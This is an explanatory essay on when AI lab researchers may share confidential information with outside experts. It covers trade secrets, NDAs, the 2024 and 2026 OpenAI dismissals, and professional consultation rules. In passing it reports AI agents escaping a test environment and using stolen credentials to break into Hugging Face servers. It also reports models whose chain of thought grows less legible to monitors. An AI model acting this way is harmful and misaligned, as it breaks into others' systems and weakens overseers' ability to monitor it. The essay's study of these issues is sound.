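# When AI researchers should share confidential lab information with outside experts

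## What counts as consulting an outside expert

Consulting an outside expert means asking someone outside the company for advice in order to do one's own work better. People who work on models at AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind ("labs", for short) run into questions about safety and security that nobody inside the company can answer well. Someone at a university, a government institute or a competitor may be able to answer them. But labs build their models in private, releasing some months later and others never, and the people who work on them promise to keep most of what they see secret. Asking a useful question often means revealing some of that confidential information.

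Suppose a researcher at a lab is watching a training run. The model writes out its reasoning, known as its chain of thought, before it answers, and the lab monitors this text for misbehaviour. Over two weeks, the model gradually stops writing down the steps that decide its answers, though the answers are still right. The researcher's colleagues have several theories about why, but no good way to choose between them. The researcher knows an academic who has studied this effect.

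The academic could probably help. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, list ways in which training can weaken the link between what a model writes and what it does: pressure to shorten the reasoning, optimisation against a monitor, and habits picked up from synthetic documents. They also propose an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for carrying information about the final output. On three models with degraded reasoning, this recovered most or all of what had been lost. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, adds that training that rewards only correct outcomes puts little pressure on a model's reasoning to stay legible, and that if human raters see the reasoning, their preferences can indirectly shape it.

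To identify the right cause, though, the academic would have to know whether this run penalises long reasoning, what the reward depends on, whether the architecture has changed, and what the text looked like before and after. All of this information is unpublished. Even asking the question would reveal that the lab has a model with this problem.

Labs do face this problem. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that, according to the company, Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, and nobody intended this. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that monitoring would keep getting harder.

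### Trade secrets and NDAs

Two legal ideas explain much of the caution around such a question. The first is the trade secret. In a guide for businesses, WIPO (2024), the UN's intellectual property agency, defines it as information that people in the field do not generally know, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A company does not have to register a trade secret, and protection has no time limit, but it ends if the information gets out or if others work it out for themselves and publish it.

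Almost any information can qualify as a trade secret. The definition in the U.S. Code (2021) runs from formulas and prototypes to methods and computer code, in any form of storage. Failures count too, since a competitor who learns what did not work can avoid trying it. According to the Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, a model instruction for juries in the western United States, facts that an employee has memorised can be trade secrets, but the skills and talents they developed on the job cannot. So the researcher in the example may use everything they have learned about debugging training runs when talking to the academic, but the settings of this particular run could be trade secrets.

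The "reasonable steps" condition gives labs a legal motive to be strict even about harmless sharing, because a lab that lets its staff talk freely about a method will have trouble persuading a court later that it guarded the method.

A non-disclosure agreement, or NDA, is a contract in which the recipient of information promises not to pass it on or use it for other purposes. The limit on use matters as much as the promise of secrecy, and qLegal's *Confidentiality Agreements* (2020) describes the purpose of an NDA as restricting what the recipient may do with the information. According to the business guide *Non-disclosure agreements*, a typical NDA states why the parties are sharing information, which information the promise covers and how long the promise lasts. It may also set a sum to be paid if the agreement is broken, and may require both sides to keep the agreement itself secret.

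By WIPO's account, information that a company shares with a partner under a confidentiality agreement is still legally secret, but information that someone gives out at a conference without such an agreement generally is not. A researcher could therefore tell the same academic the same thing in both settings, and the lab might keep its trade secret in the first but lose it in the second.

Confidential information includes trade secrets and anything else an employee has a contractual or legal duty not to share without permission, even if it has no commercial value. For example, a user's medical question to a chatbot is confidential because it concerns the user's private life.

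### What labs keep confidential, and for how long

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the file can run the model at once, without doing any research. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, RAND, 2024) is entirely about preventing this theft. If the weights are stolen, the company loses its investment, which approaches $1 billion for the largest training runs, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*. The public is also at risk if the model can do dangerous things, because a thief can remove its safeguards. Weights are most valuable before release, since AI Frontiers points out that a rival state that wants to be at the front has to steal the internal model rather than wait months for the public one. After release, their value declines as better models appear. Weights are the most closely guarded class of information,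 but they matter least here because requests for advice seldom require them.

Training methods are the hard case. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) notes that companies generally prefer to hide them, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, gives the fullest account of why. It reports that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. Someone who steals a method doesn't get a working model, but can use the method to improve every model they build afterwards. Some of the most valuable ideas also fit into a few sentences, and experts at RAND's workshop thought that an insight as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard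 phone call or a chat at a party.

A method can stay valuable for anywhere from weeks to years, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, depending on how soon somebody else finds it and how soon something better replaces it. A leak mainly hurts the company. It is less clear whether the public loses too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the wider effect of spreading general improvements "highly contested", though they worry more about cheap techniques that could help small groups get dangerous abilities out of public models. The harm also depends on the recipient. An academic without a large computing cluster cannot do much with a recipe for training a frontier model, but could pass it to someone who can.

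Capability results are findings about what a model can do. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, argues that even the fact that a developer is pursuing or has reached some capability could be a trade secret. That makes sense, since a rival who knows a capability is possible can invest in it with more confidence. The company bears most of the loss from such a disclosure, and the information stops being secret when the company releases the model or another lab shows the same result. But if the finding is that a model can help with, say, a biological weapon, details of how testers drew out that ability could endanger the public for as long as anyone has access to a model that can do the same.

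Security flaws mainly harm users and anyone else running the same software. Keeping the flaws secret matters a great deal until they are fixed and much less afterwards.

Incident facts are what a lab learns when something goes wrong, and they often concern someone else. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a hub where developers share models (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Sharing how the agents got in could hurt Hugging Face until it fixes the vulnerabilities. Sharing why they did it would mostly embarrass OpenAI, and outside researchers need that information most. If a lab treats both kinds of information as equally confidential, it protects itself as well as the victim.

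Release plans are the simplest class. An early tip helps competitors and can give someone an unfair advantage in the stock market (qLegal mentions insider trading among the things NDAs guard against), but the secret no longer matters once the release is announced. Personal data is harder because the people harmed are users or employees, the lab cannot waive their interests, and the information may never become harmless. It can also turn up unexpectedly. For example, the researcher's samples of reasoning may contain a stranger's name and address if they come from real conversations.

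The thinning chain of thought involves at least two of these classes, training methods and capability results, and possibly personal data. The label "confidential" is too broad to base a decision on. A sample of reasoning about a public maths problem and the full reward formula may both be marked confidential, but sharing the sample would do the lab very little harm.

### Purpose, recipient and permission

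Whether sharing confidential lab information counts as consultation depends on the purpose of the disclosure, who receives it, and whether someone with the authority to allow it has done so. That permission can be given expressly, through the duties of the employee's job, or by accepted custom.

| | Purpose | Recipient | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Advice that improves the employee's own work | One or a few outside experts | Necessary for anything confidential |
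| Contracted assessment | A judgement on a model or an incident | An evaluator the lab has engaged | Comes with the contract, within its scope |
| Whistleblowing | Action against wrongdoing or danger | Someone with power to act | Often absent; the law may protect the employee anyway |
| Publication | Public knowledge | Everyone | Usually follows an internal review |
| Leak | Any purpose, or none | Anyone | Absent |

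The rows overlap because a disclosure can be both a consultation and a leak. Whether it is a consultation depends on its purpose and recipient, and it is also a leak if the researcher lacked permission. A researcher who sends confidential training logs to the academic without asking anyone, sincerely wanting help, has done both. The disclosure is still a leak despite the good motives, though the missing permission does not show that the researcher wanted to expose the company. People arguing about a particular case tend to consider only one of these points.

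A consultation that involves no confidential information needs no special permission on confidentiality grounds. For example, asking an academic to explain a table in a published paper is ordinary scientific practice.

A single finding can go through several of these channels. A lab might ask an academic about its model's shrinking reasoning and also have to report it. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the evaluation of monitorability becomes a filing to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The filing is a report to an authorised recipient, and the lab can't count on technical advice in return.

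### Who the expert might be

A contracted evaluator is the easiest outsider to talk to. METR, an independent nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI's request. Such an evaluator has usually already signed terms and seen internal material, but it may lack the specialist knowledge the question requires.

Academics often have that knowledge. They also publish for a living, supervise students who will be curious about the consultation, and sometimes work with companies. *Monitorability Is Trainable*, for example, has co-authors at the chipmaker Qualcomm. A secret therefore puts even trustworthy academics in an awkward position, because they may later have the same idea independently and be unable to prove it.

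A researcher at a rival lab may be the best-informed person to consult, having perhaps seen the same thing happen to a model of similar size, but is also the riskiest for trade secrets. Conjecture, an AI company, published its internal policy on hazardous information partly in the hope that organisations with similar policies could talk more freely, each knowing what the other may share and with whom. It conceded that trust between them rested mostly on the threat of a ruined reputation, which is a weak safeguard when the information is worth a lot of money.

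Government institutes have less commercial interest in the answer. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on the institute's own pre-release model tests, so its staff have seen the problem across more than one developer. An employee should still find out whether the institute can treat a question as informal.

Employees consult lawyers for a different reason, to learn what they are allowed to say and to whom. Lawyers owe their clients a professional duty of confidentiality, which makes them unusually safe to consult. But the lab's own lawyer represents the lab, so an employee who wants advice about a conflict with the lab needs a different lawyer.

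Outside experts who can't find out what a lab is doing may have to rely on news reports. Shortly before Astra's release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* described an unpublished technique that had improved the model and would leave less of its thinking visible. OpenAI disputed the reporting. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) collected outside experts' reactions. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, could only say that the company seemed to be crossing a red line if the report was true. Some of the confidential information had become public, and the lab had received no useful advice.

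### Three borderline cases

Suppose an academic at a conference tells a lab researcher about a promising training idea and remarks that nobody has made it work at scale. The researcher, who had been talking freely, changes the subject to lunch. The researcher has said nothing confidential, but the academic has learned something. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the academic thought there was an even chance that the lab had succeeded, and that a researcher in this position changes the subject nine times in ten if the lab has succeeded and one time in ten if it hasn't. By ordinary probability, the change of subject moves the odds of success from 1:1 to 9:1. If the researcher deflected every question about unreleased work, the odds would not change. By the three tests, this exchange is not a consultation, because the researcher wanted no advice. It is an accidental leak of a capability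 result, the kind Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have in mind when they list conference presentations and casual conversation among the major risks.

An employee on a call with a contracted evaluator about last month's incident might ask in passing about the increasingly sparse reasoning of a different, unreleased model. This is a consultation, because the employee is seeking advice from an outside expert under contract. It is less clear whether the employee has permission. The contract may cover only the incident, but the employee's job or the team's usual practice may well allow more. Disputes about this have already arisen. One of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 said he was told it was because of how he had communicated with METR.

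In the last case, the researcher consults the academic with the lab's full permission, and the academic replies that the pattern looks dangerous. The researcher's managers dismiss the warning. The researcher then sends the same samples to the same academic again, this time asking them to alert a regulator. The lab's permission doesn't cover this second message, because the lab agreed only to a request for advice. The message is an attempt to blow the whistle through an intermediary. It may be justified, but the researcher can no longer rely on the lab's consent to defend it.

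## Who may authorise sharing: the OpenAI dismissals of 2024 and 2026

The researcher whose model has stopped writing down its reasoning could have permission to ask the academic in any of three ways. A manager could say yes, the researcher's job could include talking to academics about such problems, or people on the team might have been asking outsiders for years while their managers knew and didn't object. Usually either all three allow the conversation or none does, and employees seldom have to know which one they are relying on.

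OpenAI dismissed two researchers in April 2024 and three more in October 2026. The disputes seem to have arisen because the three kinds of permission did not match. Most public information about these cases comes from the dismissed researchers, and OpenAI has given few details.

### Express permission, job duties and custom

Express permission is the easiest kind to prove. Someone with the power to release the information agrees to what will be shared, with whom and for what purpose. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* gives an example. For the launch of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI trained the model towards harmful uses to estimate how much it could help a malicious actor in areas such as biology and cyberattacks. Repeating that work would have taken a lot of resources, so OpenAI invited outside assessors to review its methods and results and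 recommend changes. The invitation made it clear that staff and assessors could discuss the methods.

Even clear permission to discuss one model doesn't cover the next, and the person who gives it may lack the authority. A team leader can probably approve sharing the team's own test results outside the lab, but not another team's reward formula or a user's medical question.

An employee's duties can also imply permission to share. A company that makes someone its technical contact for an outside investigation must want that person to share information with the investigators, even if nobody has written down what. The contact can clearly answer questions about the incident, but it is less clear whether they can pass on a log nobody asked for, admit that they doubt the company's explanation, or mention a similar problem in an unreleased model. They will face choices like these many times a day,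 in calls and chat messages, and can't stop to ask a lawyer each time.

Custom is the weakest kind of permission formally, but it may well be the one people use most. A new employee sees colleagues sending drafts to friends at other organisations, notices that managers don't mind, and does the same. But managers can change their minds without announcing it. Staff and managers may also understand the custom differently. Staff may think they can share safety ideas, while managers think somebody has to check the ideas first. Custom is also hard to prove afterwards, because the evidence is other people's disclosures. Once the company has dismissed someone for sharing a document, colleagues who did the same have a good reason to keep quiet.

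In a typical dispute, the employee relies on custom or the duties of the job when sharing information, and the company later judges the disclosure by its written policy. Both sides can be telling the truth, just as a driver stopped for going slightly over the speed limit may be right that everyone drives at that speed.

### April 2024: Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov

The Information reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, though it was not clear what. Aschenbrenner worked on an AI safety team, and Izmailov worked on reasoning and had also spent time on safety. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, who had taken part in a failed attempt to force out its chief executive, Sam Altman, a few months earlier.

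Aschenbrenner gave his version in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had written a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures needed on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He checked it for sensitive information, removed a reference to a future computing cluster, and sent it to three outside researchers for feedback, which he said was normal at OpenAI. When he later asked the company what confidential information the document still contained, it pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He considered that line harmless because OpenAI had already announced a four-year timetable for its main alignment team in 2023.

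If this account is right, the disclosure was a consultation in which Aschenbrenner sought comments on his own work from a few people who knew the subject. He did not mention having express permission, and relied on custom and his own judgement of what was sensitive.

That judgement was the weak point. OpenAI could reasonably care about a planning date even if similar dates were public, since an internal document shows what staff believe when they aren't talking to investors or the press. The harm from this line still looks very small, because a rival would have learned only that people at OpenAI took the company's public timetable seriously.

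Aschenbrenner also described a separate dispute over a memo he had sent to members of the board criticising OpenAI's security. He had received a formal warning for the memo, and said the company told him it was a major reason for his dismissal. An OpenAI spokeswoman told *The New York Times* in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure, and that the company disagreed with many of his claims about its work.

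OpenAI's third complaint was reportedly about how Aschenbrenner had engaged on policy. *OpenAI #8*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, recounts that Aschenbrenner had told a think tank, and a friend in a private message, that he thought AGI would probably become a government project. Aschenbrenner maintained that such conversations were within OpenAI's norms, and that several dozen former colleagues agreed. Mowshowitz concluded that if Aschenbrenner's statements were "true and complete", the leaking charge was at best a pretext, since a team had gone through all of his communications and this was the worst it found.

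Aschenbrenner can report what the company told him, but he can't show that it told him everything. His account also explains little about Izmailov, and there is no good reason to assume the two cases were alike.

### October 2026: what OpenAI said

On October 1, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The company said an investigation had confirmed that the researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

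*OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reported that nobody outside the company then knew exactly what information was at issue or who had received it. Bloomberg had reported that at least some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, but had not linked that information to any one of the three. If Bloomberg was right, the company had an ordinary security reason to worry, since a description of how its systems fit together could help an intruder even if it contained nothing about models.

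The researchers published a letter on October 8, and OpenAI replied on X the next day. It said the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (2026). OpenAI denied that it had dismissed them for raising safety concerns. But it didn't describe the breach, and according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), it didn't directly answer reporters who asked which policies the three had broken.

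An employer can have decent reasons for saying so little. Describing a leak may disclose the same information again, and publicly accusing named people risks a lawsuit. But without details, outsiders can't check the claim of a further breach, and the researchers can't rebut it.

### The researchers' accounts

Korbak, Wang and Balesni's letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, went to three bodies that oversee or advise on safety at OpenAI. Their general defence is that they acted within the company's working norms at the time and, as far as they believe, dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required. The details differ greatly between the three researchers.

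Korbak's case is the clearest example of permission implied by a job. He was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He had also studied why the chain of thought had become harder to monitor in models of Astra's class, a problem close to the imagined researcher's. In the letter, the three say that the investigation was unprecedented, that OpenAI was developing its policies as it went, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. They add that close communication was essential to building trust with the investigators.

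Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job. By his account, OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and a guard took his badge and walked him out. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he said the company had given him one reason, "the way I communicated with METR", with no details and nothing in writing.

That is a strong reply to a charge of talking to METR at all, but a weaker one to a charge about a particular message, because someone whose job is to talk to investigators can still tell them something outside the investigation's scope. Neither side has published the messages, and METR declined to comment to NPR.

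Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not link the dismissals to communication with METR or to the Hugging Face incident. The company told NPR, however, that the mishandling of information "went beyond" the three employees' work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that this work was at least part of the complaint. Korbak's account and OpenAI's could both be accurate if the company had further reasons that it didn't give him, but then he had no opportunity to answer them.

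Balesni was working on commitments between AI companies to keep their models' reasoning monitorable. He says OpenAI told him on his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, and he denies ever sharing any. According to the letter, he coordinated with board members and senior executives, understood that senior people supported the work, checked in with the managers above him, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

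Balesni has a better claim to permission than Aschenbrenner, because he says his superiors knew about the work. But an executive can support a project, and a manager can accept weekly summaries of it, without reading or approving the documents that are shared. The letter doesn't make clear whether anyone approved these materials. As with Aschenbrenner, the removal of sensitive details is evidence of care, but it doesn't show that the company agreed about what was sensitive. The recipients may matter too, because an agreement between companies presumably requires talking to rivals, who would gain the most from OpenAI's technical information.

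Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for accessing an executive's email, and by her account the case had nothing to do with consulting anyone. She says she had received access to the inbox for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but IT failed to do so. The executive's messages then appeared in her inbox alongside her own. She opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes, and asked IT again to remove the access.

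Her account involves no outside expert and no disclosure. If it is right, she once had express permission to read the inbox and kept the technical access after the reason for that permission ended. Having access to a message does not give an employee permission to read it, so OpenAI had a legitimate interest in what happened. Still, most security teams would welcome an employee reporting such a mistake within minutes, and dismissing people who do so would discourage others from coming forward. OpenAI has not publicly confirmed or disputed the details.

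The three cases should therefore not all count as examples of OpenAI punishing people for consulting outsiders. Korbak and Balesni both say the company objected to their contact with outsiders. Wang's case belongs with theirs only if the email was a pretext. Wang seems to believe it was but has not shown it, writing only that the reasons the three had received were "simply not adding up".

In the letter, the three also deny a rumour that they were the source for The Information's story about the technique behind Astra, and say the story damaged their own efforts to agree limits on unmonitorable designs. They say nobody at OpenAI raised the allegations about a shared board-level memo with them, and they think those allegations rest on a mistaken assumption.

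| | Agreed or uncontested | Disputed | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He was the technical contact for METR | Whether he broke policy | Which messages, if any, OpenAI objected to |
| Balesni | He worked on monitoring models' reasoning | Whether he mishandled sensitive information | What he sent, who received it and who approved it |
| Wang | OpenAI dismissed her; the story of the email is her own | Whether she broke policy | What the email contained, and OpenAI's version of how she came to open it |
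| All three | OpenAI investigated before dismissing them | Whether the policies were clear, and whether the researchers' views on safety played a part | Which policies they broke, and what the further "breach of trust" was |

Some people described the three as whistleblowers. Nolan reports that Congressman Greg Casar wrote that it looked as if OpenAI was firing whistleblowers. Nolan thought the researchers probably wouldn't qualify for legal protection as whistleblowers. The researchers defend themselves differently, saying that working with outsiders was part of an ordinary job the company had given them.

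### After the letter

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors less access. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors and would announce the details in the coming weeks.

A contract with an outside organisation such as METR can establish what its staff may see inside OpenAI, but it doesn't settle whether an OpenAI researcher may send ten samples of reasoning to a professor. The letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. In an internal memo that the company shared with NPR, a research leader wrote that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations.

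A company can agree that there should be clear rules without showing people the rules. OpenAI's staff can read internal policies that the public can't, so the rules may be clearer inside the company than they look from outside. But the researchers also had access to those policies, and they wrote that everyone at OpenAI was now "left guessing where the line is".

### Do unclear rules deter legitimate consultation?

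The letter's broader argument is that unclear rules and sudden dismissals will stop employees from seeking help they should seek. It depends on several claims, some better supported than others.

Korbak and colleagues write that people who work on safety see risks before anyone else and rely on outside experts to work out how to deal with them. This reliance is easy to accept for at least some safety questions, because one company is unlikely to employ the best person for every question. But it doesn't follow that outside experts need confidential information to help with every such question.

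Another claim is that employees can't tell in advance which consultations are acceptable. OpenAI denies this, saying its policies were clear. The researchers' best evidence for the claim is the Hugging Face investigation, where they say the company was making policy as events unfolded. Rules can also be clear about some disclosures and vague about others. Everyone at a lab knows not to send model weights to a friend, but far fewer are likely to know whether a cleaned-up graph of an unreleased model's behaviour counts as research information.

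The argument also assumes employees believe that a wrong guess could end their careers at the company. After October 2026 they plausibly do, whatever actually happened, because they saw three colleagues leave within days, and at least one of the three says he received nothing in writing.

An example with invented figures shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose an employee values a piece of outside advice at 1 unit and the loss of their job at 50. Asking is then worthwhile for them only if the chance of dismissal is below 2%. If a clear rule permits the question, the chance is close to zero and they ask. If the rule is so vague that they put the chance at 5%, the expected loss is 2.5 units and they stay silent, even though the company might have been glad for them to ask. In practice too, the employee bears nearly all of the harm from a wrong guess, while the company and the public get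 most of the benefit of good advice.

Vague rules can also fail to stop the disclosures a company most wants to prevent. An employee might value an improper disclosure at 3 units and stand to lose 50 units if dismissed. Under a clear prohibition that carries a 50% chance of dismissal, the expected loss is 25 units, so the employee is deterred. If vagueness lowers the chance to 5%, the expected loss is 2.5 units and the employee goes ahead. This could happen in borderline cases, where the company can't easily punish someone for breaking a rule that nobody can state, but not with flagrant leaks, which any company would punish under any wording.

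Vague written rules do little damage, though, if an employee can ask a manager first, get an answer within a day, and be protected by that answer afterwards. Balesni's account is worrying mainly because it suggests that a manager's approval may not protect the employee. He says he checked with his managers and had the support of senior people, and OpenAI dismissed him anyway. If his managers had approved what he shared, asking first offers little protection. They may have approved only the general project, in which case the lesson is narrower: employees need written approval for the specific document from someone entitled to give it.

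OpenAI responded that its work requires "a high degree of trust", ABC News reported. The company did not elaborate, but there is a good argument for this. A lab can show its safety researchers new training methods, incident logs and half-finished models only if it expects them not to pass these on. Without that trust, it will show sensitive material to fewer people, and some safety researchers will lose access. Rules also can't cover every case, so a company has to rely on its employees' judgement, and it can't keep relying on someone whose judgement it no longer trusts. On this view, firm action against careless sharing protects openness inside the company.

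This is a good argument for enforcing the rules but a poor one for leaving people unsure what they are. OpenAI could describe the conduct it objected to without revealing the secret. For example, it could tell remaining staff that it will dismiss people who send descriptions of unreleased systems to outsiders without written approval. Describing the conduct might create some legal risk for the company in a live dispute, but general guidance that names nobody should create much less.

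In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, Koch (2026) goes further and accuses OpenAI of contradicting itself by promising to share information with evaluators and then reportedly firing people for allegedly doing so. The timing was awkward, because Altman had called employee-like access for evaluators "a great idea" on September 12, less than three weeks before news of the dismissals broke. But inviting evaluators in through an agreed channel is consistent with punishing staff who share material outside it. OpenAI hasn't released the facts that would show whether it did this. Koch, Turner and Scorah say they help AI whistleblowers, so they aren't neutral observers.

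The argument also doesn't establish how many consultations employees have abandoned. The researchers write that their former colleagues have become afraid to speak and to work as they used to. They are in a good position to hear this, but colleagues who are already upset are more likely to contact a dismissed friend than those who think the policies are fine.

Speaking out also differs from seeking advice. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a public petition on pacing AI development. A similar number might sign another today, but far fewer would send a graph to an academic. A survey only of whether staff felt free to raise concerns would not measure their willingness to seek outside advice.

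A better survey would ask staff at several labs whether they had recently decided against asking an outside expert a question, whether the question involved confidential information, and whether they would have asked it if they had known it was allowed. Someone outside the labs would have to run the survey and keep responses anonymous, since people who fear dismissal for talking to outsiders are unlikely to tell their employer. OpenAI could also compare the number of consultations and of requests for permission before and after October 2026. If both fell, that would support the researchers' claim. If requests rose and consultations held steady, employees had probably started asking permission first.

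## Asking for advice without revealing the secret

Employees who are unsure what they may share can sometimes avoid disclosing too much by leaving confidential information out of their questions. They can ask about a hypothetical situation that raises the same problem, describe the real situation without names or identifying details, or cut the confidential passages from a document and send the rest.

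Redaction is probably the riskiest of these, because anything the editor overlooks gets shared. Aschenbrenner, for example, cut a mention of a computing cluster from his document but left in the planning date that OpenAI later complained about. Someone writing a hypothetical has to choose each fact to include, so an oversight is more likely to make the question less useful than to reveal something confidential.

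Lawyers and psychologists have strict duties of secrecy and also need advice from colleagues, so their professional bodies have written rules for this.

### How lawyers consult each other

Under Model Rule 1.6 of the American Bar Association (ABA), the main professional body for American lawyers, almost everything a lawyer learns while representing a client is confidential, including the client's name and even facts that are already public. The lawyer may reveal this information if the client gives informed consent or has implicitly authorised the disclosure by hiring the lawyer. In Formal Opinion 98-411, issued in 1998, the ABA's ethics committee concluded that this implied permission generally lets a lawyer ask someone at another firm for help.

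The American Bar Association's *Confidentiality Obligations of Lawyers Posting to Listservs* (2024), a later opinion, restates the rule and its conditions. The lawyer asking for advice has to keep the client anonymous or present the matter as a hypothetical, and the circumstances must be such that the other lawyer won't pass the information on or use it against the client.

*Can We Talk*, by the law professors Moss and Bridge (1999), concludes that the implied permission doesn't cover privileged communications between lawyer and client, or anything else the client wouldn't want disclosed, such as unpublished facts that could harm or embarrass them. The lawyer has to ask the client before sharing these. A lawyer who avoids asking because she expects a refusal can't logically claim that the client implicitly agreed. The same applies to a lab employee who doesn't ask a manager for fear of being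 refused.

The committee also advised lawyers to get a promise of confidentiality, because without one the consulted lawyer may owe the client nothing. In the committee's example, a lawyer asks a colleague a hypothetical tax question without asking for confidentiality. The colleague later takes on a divorce case and realises that the new client's spouse is the person in the tax question. By the committee's reasoning, the colleague may use the information against that spouse.

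Moss and Bridge thought this advice would teach lawyers asking for help to always get a promise, while teaching the lawyers they asked to refuse, since a promise could force them to turn away a client later. An academic who publishes on the subject has a similar reason to hesitate. Moss and Bridge expected askers to respond by making their questions more general, which would protect clients better but produce less useful advice.

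In 2024 the committee refused to extend the implied permission to listservs, the email groups in which lawyers swap questions. The asker usually doesn't know who is reading, can't get every reader to promise confidentiality, and may be writing to the opposing lawyer. Lawyers may still ask general questions that nobody could connect to a particular client or situation, but even a question that names no one can fail that test. Suppose a lawyer asks whether police may search a bin outside a house without a warrant. A reader who can guess the client's identity can infer that police searched the client's bin and found evidence, that the lawyer wants to keep it out of court, and that the lawyer isn't sure of the law.

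The committee saw more risk for lawyers with only one client, such as in-house lawyers, and in small professional communities where people know each other's work. The UNC School of Government's *Confidentiality Obligations for Local Government Lawyers Participating in Listservs* adds that some lawyers' email signatures name the client. A lab researcher has one employer and works in a small field. The academic knows where the researcher works, so changing "our model" to "a model" hides almost nothing.

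A separate exception covers lawyers who need advice about their own conduct. Rule 1.6(b)(4) lets a lawyer reveal confidential information without the client's consent, as far as reasonably necessary, "to secure legal advice about the lawyer's compliance with these Rules". *Seeking Advice about Compliance with Ethics Rules* (Ratnaswamy, 2023) quotes the rationale that lawyers' compliance with the rules is important enough to justify the disclosure. Ratnaswamy advises lawyers to check that the adviser has no conflict of interest and to reveal no more than the adviser needs, which may be nothing if a hypothetical is enough. The District of Columbia's version of the rule, published by the D.C. Bar, also covers advice on complying with the law in general.

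The exception is useful because people unsure whether they may share something often can't explain the problem without sharing some of it. Lab employees have no professional code that gives them the same exception. How far the law protects them when they talk to a lawyer is a separate matter.

### The psychologists' rule

Under the American Psychological Association's standard 4.06, psychologists who consult colleagues may not disclose confidential information that could reasonably identify a client, a research participant, or any other person or organisation to whom they owe confidentiality. The exceptions are when the person or organisation has consented or when "the disclosure cannot be avoided". In every case, psychologists may disclose only what the consultation requires. The full wording is in SIOP's *Select Ethical Standards from the APA Ethics Code*, a summary from a society of workplace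 psychologists.

The second exception makes this rule more permissive than the lawyers' rule. A psychologist may apparently identify a client if they can't get useful advice otherwise, while a lawyer usually has to ask the client first. A draft revision, the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024), keeps the exception but puts the duty to share as little as possible first.

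The standard also protects organisations, so a lab could adapt it almost word for word. The "cannot be avoided" exception would be difficult to apply. A psychologist's consultation usually exposes one client to one colleague, but a training method can be worth a great deal to a rival. An employee who badly wants an answer also isn't the best judge of whether disclosure is avoidable.

### Why removing details can fail

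Both professions rely on removing identifying details, and census research shows how easily that can go wrong. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) uses 1990 US census data to estimate how many people could be identified from a few ordinary facts. According to the Data Privacy Lab's *Identifiability Project*, postcode, sex and date of birth were probably enough to identify 87% of the population, or 216 million of 248 million people. With the town instead of the postcode, the figure was 53%, and with the county it was 18%.

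A rough calculation by Hayes (2014) in *American Scientist* shows why the share is so high. Suppose 300 million Americans, half of them male, are spread evenly over 30,000 postcodes and 36,500 possible birth dates. Each postcode has 5,000 men. The chance that none of the other 4,999 men in a man's postcode shares his birth date is (36,499/36,500)^4,999, or about 87%. On these assumptions, a postcode alone matches 10,000 people and a birth date alone matches about 8,000, but postcode, birth date and sex together usually match only one.

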